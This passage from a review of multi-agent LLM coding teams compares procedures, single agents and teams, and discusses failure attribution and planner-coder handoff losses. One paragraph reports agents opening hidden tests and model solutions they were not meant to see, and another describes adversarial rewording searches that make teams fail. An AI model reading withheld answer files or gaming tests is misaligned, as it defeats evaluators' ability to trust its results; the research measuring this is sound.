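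### Moved and uncovered failures

Haiku's results point to another explanation for the rise in wrong logic. Once the procedure made Haiku produce nearly all its classes, errors that were already likely could appear in classes that used to be missing. These are uncovered failures, which had stayed hidden because runs used to fail at an earlier stage.

Suppose a chess program crashes as soon as someone starts it. After a programmer fixes the crash, players discover that they can't castle. The fix revealed a fault that was already there, so the program is closer to working even though it has as many known faults as before. A moved failure is different because the procedure causes it, and removing the procedure would remove the error.

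Hidden faults are common in ordinary software. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding bugs, reports that faults hid or exposed one another's effects in 67% of multi-fault programs in one study and 80% in another.

The main type of failure can also vary between models when the procedure stays the same. *CLI-Universe* (2026) compares models on command-line tasks and assigns each failed run one main cause. The strongest models failed mostly at verification. A weaker 32-billion-parameter model failed most often during execution (44% of its failures), for example by repeating the same operation, and only 27% of its failures concerned verification.

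These figures are consistent with a more capable system getting past early obstacles and failing at later ones. But they are shares of each model's failures, so if a model stops getting stuck during execution, its verification share rises even if it makes no more verification errors than before.

### Separating the two by arithmetic

For the class-writing tasks, a simple calculation gives a first estimate. It leaves out the classes with missing code and asks how often wrong logic appeared in the rest. For Haiku, with the direct prompt and then with the full procedure, the rates are:

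$$\frac{18}{100-50} = 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{43}{100-2} \approx 44\%$$

At the original rate of 36%, about 35 of the 98 complete classes from the full procedure would have wrong logic. So about 17 of the 25 additional cases would be failures that the procedure uncovered, and only about eight would be new. With so few classes, a difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance.

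The same calculation gives a different result for the other two models, which had hardly any missing code for the procedure to fix.

| Share of classes without missing code | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 36% → 52% | 29% → 52% | 36% → 44% |
| Faults in the benchmark itself | 49% → 60% | 53% → 49% | 48% → 50% |
| Passed all tests | 36% → 21% | 46% → 32% | 42% → 22% |

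Wrong-logic errors rose by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-V3. Almost none of that increase can be existing errors that the procedure uncovered, so the procedure seems to have caused new ones.

The benchmark's own faults provide a check on this method, because no procedure can add mistakes to the task descriptions or tests. For Haiku, the number of classes with such a fault rose from 24 to 49, but the rate among complete classes stayed at about half, as expected if the procedure was uncovering existing faults. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose by 11 points when it should have stayed level. The reviewers examined only failed classes, so they may have found more faults of every kind because more classes failed. That weakens the evidence that GPT-4o-mini's wrong logic was new. DeepSeek-V3 provides the clearest evidence of new wrong logic, because its wrong logic rose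 steeply while its rate of benchmark faults fell slightly.

Within this category, the rate of wrong algorithms, the errors that depend most on the model's own ability, rose by only two to five points for each model. Violations of an explicit instruction grew much faster, from 2 to 12 for GPT-4o-mini, from 1 to 5 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 4 for Haiku. A developer working from someone else's design would likely make this mistake more often.

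DeepSeek-V3 also had 11 more classes with Python syntax errors. Shafin and colleagues count these in the same category as wrong logic, so syntax errors account for nearly half of that model's apparent rise in wrong logic.

The over-strict checks are the best candidates for moved failures. They appeared in none of the 300 direct answers, about 245 of which had no missing code. If the models were prone to this error even without procedures, some of those 245 answers should have contained it.

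The number of Haiku's classes that passed all their tests barely changed with the procedure, from 21 to 22, and Shafin and colleagues treat Haiku as the exception among the three models. Among complete classes, however, its pass rate fell from 42% to 22%, a larger drop than either of the other models had. Single functions follow the same pattern. Haiku's overall share of correct functions rose from 37% to 63%, but if half of its direct answers contained no usable functions, the rate in the other half was about 74%. The procedure apparently helped Haiku produce many more complete classes but made each one less likely to be correct.

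This assumes that the 50 tasks for which Haiku wrote a complete class without help were no easier than the others. They may have been easier. If so, the procedure added harder tasks to the comparison, and those tasks would account for some of the decline from 42% to 22%. Only results for the same tasks in both conditions would show how much.

A failed answer can also have more than one label, and GPT-4o-mini's 65 failed direct answers had 112. If some of Haiku's classes with missing code were also labelled as wrong logic, the true rate of wrong logic in its complete classes was below 36%, and more of the later rise came from new errors. The estimate of 17 uncovered cases is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

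This calculation does not work for MetaGPT and ChatDev with Qwen, because ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs, and the remaining six are too few to estimate how often its checks would have failed otherwise. With CodeLlama, ChatDev's agents had the same problem in 97 runs, yet the judge still found 161 verification failures. Failing to stop evidently does not hide verification failures from the judge, which makes hidden errors a less likely explanation for ChatDev's low count with Qwen.

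### An experiment that could tell them apart

All these estimates are based on labels assigned after a run ended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such labels cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened in the same run. They recommend stopping a run at some point, changing one thing the agent has seen, and continuing from the same state. If the outcome reliably changes, the thing that was altered was a cause.

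Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested suspected causes of failure in a similar way. Their software takes a failed run, edits the plan or instruction that seems to be at fault, keeps everything before it, and reruns the rest. On two sets of general assistant tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes, and it confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes.

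Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each rescue the same run, so naming a single cause can be misleading. In one example, an agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Either correcting the instruction or having the browsing agent report the missing control might have prevented the error. Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 failures that other researchers had labeled with one responsible agent and step, and considered 14 of those labels uncertain.

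A small experiment would do much to explain Haiku's results. Researchers could repeat the direct prompt until it produced a complete class for each of the 50 tasks that lack one, then run the tests on all 100 classes. If about 44 classes had wrong logic, the procedure had only uncovered those errors. If the number stayed at about 36, the procedure probably added the rest. The experiment would also show whether the missing classes belonged to harder tasks.

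MetaGPT and ChatDev need a more elaborate test. Researchers could give both teams the same correct design document, such as one listing every rule of chess and every interface, and let each team continue from there. A bad design could then not explain either team's errors. If MetaGPT still produced more faulty programs, its later stages would be responsible. If the two teams did equally well, the original difference must have started earlier.

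A correct document would not fully test the checks, because a tester has little to find when the team makes few mistakes. A second version could give both teams the same program with one known fault, such as allowing castling out of check, and count how often each team notices it. Both versions should use an outside set of tests to measure the outcome, so that the result does not depend on how a judge interprets MAST.

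A difference between two restarted teams could come from the restart itself, unless researchers check that a restarted run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one with the same random seed. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 states at a low rate of tool failures and in 20 at a higher rate, because the saved copies had not recorded how far the random-number generator had advanced. After the researchers saved that as well, all 24 continuations matched.

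*ChainSWE*, a benchmark cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, has already put coding agents through a test similar to the one with the correct document. The agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited code from earlier repairs. About 48% of the later failures were attributable to the inherited code. A late-stage error is therefore often caused by an earlier one, even if it is labeled only by the stage where it surfaced.

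*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on a fixed procedure, which used maths problems instead of code. Four agents worked in order. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out and the fourth formatted the answer. In the strict version, each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. The researchers compared the strict version with a single call to the same model and with a version where every agent also saw the original problem.

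| Correct answers on 120 problems (%) | Single call | Strict procedure | Procedure with the problem visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

With three of the four models, the strict procedure solved fewer problems than a single call, and its small lead with Phi-4 could be due to chance. The procedure must have caused some of the three models' errors, because each solved more of the same problems without it. Letting every agent see the problem removed the loss for the two Qwen models, so the restriction on what agents could see had caused it. Llama-3.1-8B recovered only part of its loss.

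Bu and colleagues then planted the same wrong value in the first agent's output and repeated the comparison. With Qwen3-14B, teams using the strict procedure got 21% of the problems right, and teams using the version with the problem visible got 60%. They also ran each version without the planted error, so they could separate the damage done by the error from that done by the procedure.

The result does not apply to every procedure. With all four models, a version with three stages instead of four did about as well as a single call, even though its agents could not see the original problem either. The models were also small and ran with extended reasoning switched off. A comparable experiment on MetaGPT or ChatDev would need a version without the procedure, an identical planted error, and matching runs without that error.

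## Does the gain come from the procedure or from extra tests, computation and information?

Bu and colleagues' strict procedure lost accuracy because it hid the original problem from later agents. Procedures for software teams usually give agents more information and computation. Compared with a single prompt, the team makes more model calls, reads and writes more text, and often runs its code and sees the errors. Any of these could raise a score even if the roles and the order of work had no effect. MetaGPT's lead over GPT-4 used well on HumanEval came almost entirely from running the code. The loop that helped ChatDev also gave its agents more rounds.

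### What a difference in scores can show

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) treats an agent team as a network that ends in one decision. Information enters the network from outside, through the user's request, documents and tool results. Agents build their messages from this information, so a message can preserve or lose it but can't add to it.

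The formal version compares the lowest average loss that any decision rule can reach with given information:

$$V(H) = \inf_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(H),\, Y)\big]$$

Here *H* is the information, *Y* is the correct answer, δ is a rule for turning information into an answer, and ℓ measures how bad a wrong answer is. If an agent writes a message *M* using only *H*, then *V(M)* is at least as large as *V(H)*. An ideal decision maker with all the information therefore does at least as well as any team that passes it along in messages.

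A test run can improve on this limit because it adds information that a reviewer can't add by rereading the same code. This distinction is less clear for short programs, since a perfect reasoner could work out the result from the code. But real models often misread code, so the result is still new information for them.

If a team differs from its rival in structure and also has more information, the difference in their scores can't be credited to the structure. For example, suppose half the programs in a set work. An agent that reads a program judges it correctly 70% of the time, and a test run gives the right verdict 90% of the time. In the team, one agent reads or tests the program and reports its verdict to another, but one report in ten gets reversed.

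| Correct verdicts | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 70% | 90% |
| Team | 66% | 82% |

The team's 82% is the chance that the test and the report are both right, plus the chance that both are wrong and the errors cancel out (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers who compare a team that runs tests with a single agent that doesn't will find the team ahead by 12 points. If the single agent can also run the test, it beats the team by eight points.

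In a small experiment in a later version of Ao and colleagues' paper, a planner agent assigned service providers to appointments using short reports from other agents, and got five of eight assignments right. A reviewer with the same reports also ended with five. A reviewer that could request the full records got all eight right, after an average of 2.25 extra reads. Eight cases are very few, but they also calculated that even the best possible decisions from the short reports would be wrong about 45% of the time. The planner had already made those decisions, so rereading the reports could not have helped.

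The theory's application to procedures is limited because it assumes a single decision maker that uses information perfectly, which a language model does not do. Ao and colleagues accept that more reasoning about the same evidence can improve a model's answer. A procedure could therefore help a model notice information it already has, an effect the theory neither predicts nor rules out.

### One agent in every role

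In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the procedure but removed the separate agents. A single model worked through the team's steps in one conversation, receiving each role's instructions in turn and using the same tools. In a team like MetaGPT's, it would play the product manager first and then the architect.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and two kinds of workflow. Some came from AFlow, an automatic generator by MetaGPT's developers, and others from the researchers' own OneFlow, which tends to use fewer agents with longer instructions. The benchmarks cover programming (HumanEval and MBPP), maths (GSM8K and MATH) and questions about texts (HotpotQA and DROP).

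| Score (%) | Direct prompt | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

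A single agent did at least as well as the team on all six benchmarks with OneFlow, but did worse on four of them with AFlow, by up to 3.7 points. Xu and colleagues summarize that a single agent matches or slightly exceeds the team, which fits the OneFlow results better than the AFlow results.

The steps themselves seem to have helped. A single agent following OneFlow beat the direct prompt by 2.4 to 15.5 points. On DROP, however, a plain instruction to reason step by step raised the score to 78.9, which was most of the gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using separate agents than against using procedures.

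Information was not quite equal here either, because the single agent saw the whole conversation while separate agents saw less of it. This may partly explain why the single agent did well. The workflows also had an advantage over the direct prompt, because Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, designed them by trial and error on a fifth of each benchmark's questions. Unlike a procedure that people write in advance, they could contain lessons from failures in those trials.

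Two other studies also found little benefit from elaborate teams. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared six ways of organising code generation on HumanEval, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The leanest designs, built around a debugger, matched or beat the more elaborate ones and produced simpler code. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions by searching for information. Delegating to other agents did not consistently improve accuracy. When the model lacked the necessary knowledge, it did much better using the search tools itself.

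### A comparison of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers tested nine models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on up to six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team debates, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and also debates.

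All versions had the same instructions and tools. Kim and colleagues also gave every version the same maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the change relative to the single agent's score, from the worst kind of team to the best.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
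| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, independent agents gained 2% and centralised teams lost 19%. The average over all benchmarks and teams was a loss of 0.3%, but it means little when results differ this much by task.

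Recorded runs suggest why dividing work among agents suits some tasks better than others. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing. In financial analysis, separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time.

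Most of the finance gain did not require coordination. The independent agents, which exchanged no messages, had the smallest improvement, but at 57% it was still about 70% of the best team's. This could be because several agents can search more sources than one agent in the same number of rounds.

The software result is the most relevant to MetaGPT and ChatDev, but it is imprecise because each model attempted only 20 bugs. The hybrid team's 2% loss amounts to about two of 160 attempts. Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. That threshold depends on a coefficient that did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.49), so it is a rough guide at best.

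These teams differ in who talks to whom, but they have no prescribed requirements documents or fixed testing stage, so the comparison tests only part of a standard operating procedure. Destefanis and Aste (2026) isolated an even smaller part in *When Agents Coordinate*. They gave teams of eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the same programming task and, in half of the conditions, told one agent that it was the coordinator. Teams succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and 69 of 93 runs with one.

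Those runs repeated the main experiment in a sealed environment, because agents had originally found information they were not meant to have. They had opened the hidden tests in 234 of 1,902 runs and the model solution in 77. In the sealed version, agents opened a decoy of the test file in 80% of runs. A table of tools and budgets would not show access to such information, and a larger team has more agents that might look for it.

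### What equal computation means

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched average reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, but did not describe an enforced limit on each attempt. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2, an increase of 285%. Kim and colleagues give the same figure for the centralised teams' extra tokens, so it is unclear how much more computation the teams used. If they used much more, their losses on planning count more heavily against teams, and their gain on finance is weaker evidence of good coordination.

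Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. In a pilot for the same study, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At that ratio, matching the total tokens read and written would mostly penalise a team for giving each agent a copy of the same instructions. The study therefore limits the combined number of tokens the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other.

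*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It compared a single agent with a team working in sequence on questions that require several facts, and matched the number of thinking tokens requested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 100 tokens, the team got 46.2% right and the single agent 33.3%. But the team wrote 527 visible words to the single agent's 138, and these did not count towards the budget, so the team's lead could simply come from doing its thinking in the visible text. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%, and it stayed slightly ahead at every larger budget.

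### Five ways to forecast an event

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) designed the study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* around Ao and colleagues' argument. Five team designs forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All five used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, prompt template and limit on each reply. The events were all settled after the model's training data ended, and web search was off.

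In the ensemble, three agents forecast separately and the software averages their answers. In the debate, agents criticise each other and revise. In another design, a coordinator divides the question among specialists. In the pipeline, agents research, analyse and forecast in a fixed order, which makes it the closest to a standard operating procedure. In the consensus design, agents keep revising until they nearly agree or run out of rounds.

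The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, so lower is better. One question asked whether Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, and she did. Four designs gave this a probability of 83% to 87%, for an error of about 0.02. The consensus team settled on 35%, for an error of 0.42. The score also splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

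Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
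| Coordinator and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted an error pattern for each of the five designs and count three of the predictions as upheld. This count is generous because it includes the debate and consensus designs. The debate design had low resolution, as predicted, but only average calibration. They predicted that the consensus design would have very low calibration error relative to the point of agreement, but its calibration error was the highest of the five. The coordinator design's results clearly contradicted the prediction of low calibration error.

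None of the ten pairwise differences in Brier score was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.075, and the threshold after correcting for ten comparisons is 0.005. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need roughly 400 to 500 questions to confirm that the consensus design is worse than the others. The ensemble and the coordinator design scored so similarly that telling them apart would take more than a million questions.

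The study did not fix total computation, although the paper's introduction lists a constant token budget per question. The pipeline had the best score but used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble, so its small lead could come from the extra computation. More computation did not reliably help, though, since the coordinator design used over three times as many tokens as the ensemble and scored no better.

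The ensemble and the consensus design are the cleanest comparison because both had three agents and used about 15,000 tokens, and they differed mainly in whether the agents had to agree. The ensemble did better by 0.022 (p = 0.082). If that difference is real, it comes from structure, and requiring agreement made results worse.

No design beat the market prices, which scored 0.152. Web search was off, so the teams had little to add to what traders already knew. Because every design had the same limited information, the study provides little evidence about procedures that help mainly by having agents gather more.

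### The case for counting tests as part of the procedure

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let computation vary because they regard it as a consequence of the design. Defenders of procedures can extend this reasoning to tests and information. If a hospital requires every abnormal blood test to be repeated, comparing its patients only with others who also had two tests would hide the rule's benefit, because the rule's purpose is to make the second test happen. Similarly, a procedure that makes agents test each file may deserve credit for what the tests find.

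The best evidence for this view comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), in which six models reviewed material with planted defects across 1,200 runs. The instructions required agents to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents in half of the runs and prohibited it in the other half. The same files were available either way, but agents that delegated read more of them and reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9% for agents working alone. The way of working changed how much of the available information the agents used, whereas an ideal decision maker would have read everything in both conditions.

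The way a system uses computation can also matter more than the amount. *EvoMAS* (2026) introduces a method for evolving a team's design and tests it on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single agent fixed 33.6% of the bugs with 2.3 million tokens, and still fixed 33.6% when it kept trying until it had used 29 million. Choosing the best of ten separate attempts took 40 million tokens and raised the rate to 37.8%. The evolved team fixed 42.7% with 29 million tokens. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evolved team still led by 7.7 points at a matched budget.

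Xu and colleagues' cost data support the same conclusion. On all six benchmarks, voting among several GPT-4o-mini answers cost more and scored lower than running OneFlow with one agent. On MBPP, voting cost $0.177 and scored 71.9%, while OneFlow cost $0.063 and scored 81.4%.

This evidence supports good organisation more than it supports any fixed, human-written procedure, because both EvoMAS and OneFlow search for a design automatically. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot on tax decisions, compared a team with a single agent whose longer prompt was meant to match the team's budget. The team got 83.0% right and the single agent 76.5%, and the longer prompt had raised the single agent's score by at most one point. But the pilot had only 40 cases, and the paper concludes that the budget could still explain the difference.

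A rule about testing does not need a team, as CodeT's scores in Lin and colleagues' study showed. The rule is still a procedure if a designer puts it in one agent's instructions.

### A comparison that would decide

An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one model in four setups, with the same programming tasks, files and tools and an enforced limit on the tokens it writes. In the first, a single agent would decide how to work. In the second, a single agent would also decide how to work, but the software would make it run as many tests and attempt as many repairs as the procedure requires. In the third, a single agent would follow the whole procedure, playing every role in turn. In the fourth, a team would have a separate agent for each role, and every agent could read the full conversation, so that the team had the same information as the single agents.

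If the free agent did as well as the team, access to tools and computation would explain the gains in earlier studies. If it did worse but caught up once the software made it test, the procedure would help by ensuring that testing happens. If the agent that follows the whole procedure still did better than the free agent with required tests, the difference would have to come from the procedure's documents, roles or order of work. If the team did better still, that would be evidence that separate agents help.

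Xu and colleagues have already compared the last two versions, but without giving both the same information. The second version is the important one missing from existing comparisons. Ablations that remove testing, such as Lin and colleagues', do not show whether an agent given the same tests but not the rest of the procedure would do as well.

The experiment would need more tasks than most studies of agent teams have used. Cemri and colleagues, for example, tested their changes to ChatDev on 32 tasks. If two versions had different outcomes on 30% of the tasks, researchers would need about 230 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a net difference of 10 percentage points.

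## Do fixed message formats stop information loss between agents?

A team that starts with all the information it needs can still lose some at a handoff. Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT around documents with set headings because they expected complete documents to prevent such losses. Designers still rely on this idea. In *MarkovSim* (2026), agents that set up and run computer simulations hand over work only through files with a predefined structure. An engineer also approves the problem specification and the simulation plan.

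Critics object that a document can satisfy its format and still omit what the next agent needs. For example, a sample message format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has separate fields for the sender, receiver, time and message type, but only one free-text field for the content. In the chess example, an architect agent could fill in every field and write "use the agreed coordinates" as the content. Software would accept the message, but it wouldn't specify whether the engineer agent should store a square as "e2" or as a pair of numbers.

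Software can check whether a message's format is complete, meaning that every required field holds something of the right type. It is harder to check whether the content is sufficient for the receiver to do its job correctly, because that depends on the task and on what the receiver already knows.

### Rewording problems that teams had already solved

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, looked for this kind of loss in three teams that write code: MetaGPT; Self-Collaboration, which has a planner, a coder and a tester; and PairCoder, which generates several plans and picks the best one. They tested each team with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on problems from HumanEval, MBPP, CodeContest (programming-contest problems) and CoderEval (functions from real projects).

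The researchers had GPT-4o reword the problems that each team had solved. GPT-4o could rephrase a sentence, add one at the end, split one in two or merge two into one. In a manual check of 500 rewordings, 99.2% kept the original meaning.

They then searched for wordings that made the team fail. Their software ran the team ten times on each new wording and gave the wording a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(c_i - \hat{c}_i\right) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(1 - \text{sim}(p_i, \hat{p}_i)\right)$$

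Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if attempt *i* at the earlier wording passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the plan from that attempt. The symbols with hats are the same quantities for the new wording, and sim measures how close two plans are in meaning. A wording scored higher if it caused more failures or changed the plans more, and the software could reword it again. The team was counted as failing a problem only if all ten attempts at one wording failed.

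The table shows the share of solved problems that each team lost in this way with GPT-4o.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContest | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | 16.9% | 16.6% | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| MetaGPT | 17.9% | 12.8% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
| PairCoder | 10.1% | 7.9% | 16.1% | 66.7% |

Across all three models, the losses ranged from 7.9% to 83.3%. PairCoder had the lowest on MBPP, where it lost 25 of about 315 problems. MetaGPT with DeepSeek had the highest, losing 21 of only about 25 contest problems. Losses were generally higher on longer and more complex problems. PairCoder did badly on CoderEval because it improves its code using public test cases, which CoderEval doesn't provide.

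A loss of 7.9% means that the search found at least one harmful wording for 7.9% of the solved problems. The search could use up to 10,000 queries to find such a wording, whereas a user writes one request, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. Most other wordings of the same problems may work well.

Luck also contributes, despite the rule about ten failures. The study uses Pass@10, so a problem counts as solved if even one attempt in ten succeeds. Suppose a team solves a hard problem only once in ten attempts on average, and rewording makes no difference. The chance that ten attempts in a row fail, and the chance that this happens at least once in five rewordings, are:

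$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

The search would therefore probably report a failure even though every wording was harmless. For a problem that the team solves half the time, the chance of ten straight failures is only about 0.1%. The rule works well for easy problems but poorly for hard ones. The 83.3% comes from a benchmark on which MetaGPT solved only 15% of the problems to begin with. Running the same search without changing the wording would have shown how many failures were due to chance, but Lyu and colleagues don't report this control.

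### Sound plans with too little detail

Two software developers classified 150 of the failures by reading the plans and the code, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.88). In 113 cases (75.3%), they judged that the plan was logically correct but the code did not carry it out properly. Lyu and colleagues call this the planner-coder gap. Another 23 failures came from faulty plans, and 14 came from ambiguities in the original problem.

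In one HumanEval problem, the function must remove every number that occurs more than once in a list, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The planner told the coder to remove all duplicates but didn't define "duplicates." The coder took the more usual meaning and kept one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the planner had written the same instruction under a required heading for the program's steps, the document would have looked complete, and the step would have been correct under the intended meaning.

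Misunderstood concepts like this one made up about a third of the planner-coder failures. In another 22%, the code omitted or mishandled a condition, and in 20% it mishandled an unusual case that the plan had mentioned without stating the expected result. The rest involved complicated steps or phrases about quantity and position, such as "at least as much as".

The label is accurate only if the planner understood the problem. If a planner writes only "remove all duplicates", readers can't tell which meaning it intended, so the misunderstanding may have come before the handoff. A single model could also misread the same phrase. Lyu and colleagues' results show that a plan can satisfy a careful reader and still lack detail the coder needs. They didn't run the search on a single model, so their results don't show that teams are more fragile than one model working alone.

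### A monitor between planner and coder

Lyu and colleagues' repair has two parts. The software first rewords the user's request in two ways and divides the team's attempts among these and the original. The total number of attempts stays the same, but one badly worded phrase can't spoil them all.

The other part is a new agent called the monitor. Before coding starts, it explains the plan's main concepts and any phrases about quantity, breaks complicated steps into smaller ones, and works through three unusual cases. For the duplicates problem, it could specify that a number occurring twice should be removed entirely. After the coder finishes, the monitor reads the code without running it and checks that it matches the expanded plan. If it doesn't, the coder gets one chance to revise.

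In one MetaGPT run, the planner told the coder to handle an empty substring but didn't explain how. The monitor added examples and the logic to follow, and the coder then handled the case correctly.

The repaired teams solved 512 (about 60%) of the 860 problems that the search had made them fail. Rates ranged from 40.0% (8 of 20) for PairCoder with DeepSeek on the contest problems to 88.9% (8 of 9) for MetaGPT with DeepSeek on CoderEval. The repair helped weaker models more, with overall rates of 68% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for GPT-4o.

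Some of these problems would probably have been solved without the repair. Lyu and colleagues selected them because ten attempts had failed, and didn't rerun the unrepaired teams on them. A team with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in ten more attempts about 65% of the time. The new wordings also replace phrasing that the search had selected for being harmful. With GPT-3.5, the repair even fixed 57% of Self-Collaboration's failures that came from faulty plans, which the monitor was not designed to correct.

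A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers repeated the whole search on the repaired teams and compared the number of failures with that in the original search. PairCoder with GPT-4o improved the most, from 14 failures on HumanEval to two. Self-Collaboration's failures fell by between 28.6% and 53.8%. The increase in running time was modest, with MetaGPT's average time per attempt on HumanEval rising from 14.8 to 18.4 seconds.

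### What each part of the repair added

In the ablation, which used GPT-3.5, removing any part of the repair made it less effective. MetaGPT gained much more from having the monitor explain the plan than from rewording the request, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to MetaGPT's abstract plans. PairCoder's plans were already easier to follow, and it gained more from rewording.

Removing the code check hurt results the least, yet the code check alone achieved about 40% of the full repair's effect. This suggests that the parts fix some of the same problems. For example, if the monitor has already explained what "duplicates" means, a later check has fewer misunderstandings to find.

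Lyu and colleagues' repair rate of up to 88.9% is compatible with Cemri and colleagues' finding that better roles and checks bring only modest gains. Lyu and colleagues' rates refer only to selected failures, whereas Cemri and colleagues measured success on all tasks. MetaGPT with GPT-4o gives a fairer comparison. On HumanEval, the search reduced its score from 81.7% to 67.1%, a loss of 24 problems. The repair recovered 13 of them, which would bring the score back to 75.0% if no other problem failed. That gain of about eight percentage points is close to the 9.4 points that ChatDev gained from rewritten prompts.

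The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline figures. Lyu and colleagues add that clarifying a plan before coding may be more useful than checking the code afterwards. This doesn't necessarily require another agent. They considered putting the monitor's instructions into the planner's prompt, but chose a separate agent because it is easier to add to existing teams, and they didn't compare the two versions.

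### The same requirements in different formats

Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the format of the plans, so their experiment can't show how much a stricter format would have helped. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this directly in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), using 48 invented office tasks, such as granting access to a computer system. One agent read the request and wrote the handoff. Two others each proposed some of the settings, and a fourth made the final decision. Each request contained two requirements, background text, and a withdrawn draft that resembled a rule.

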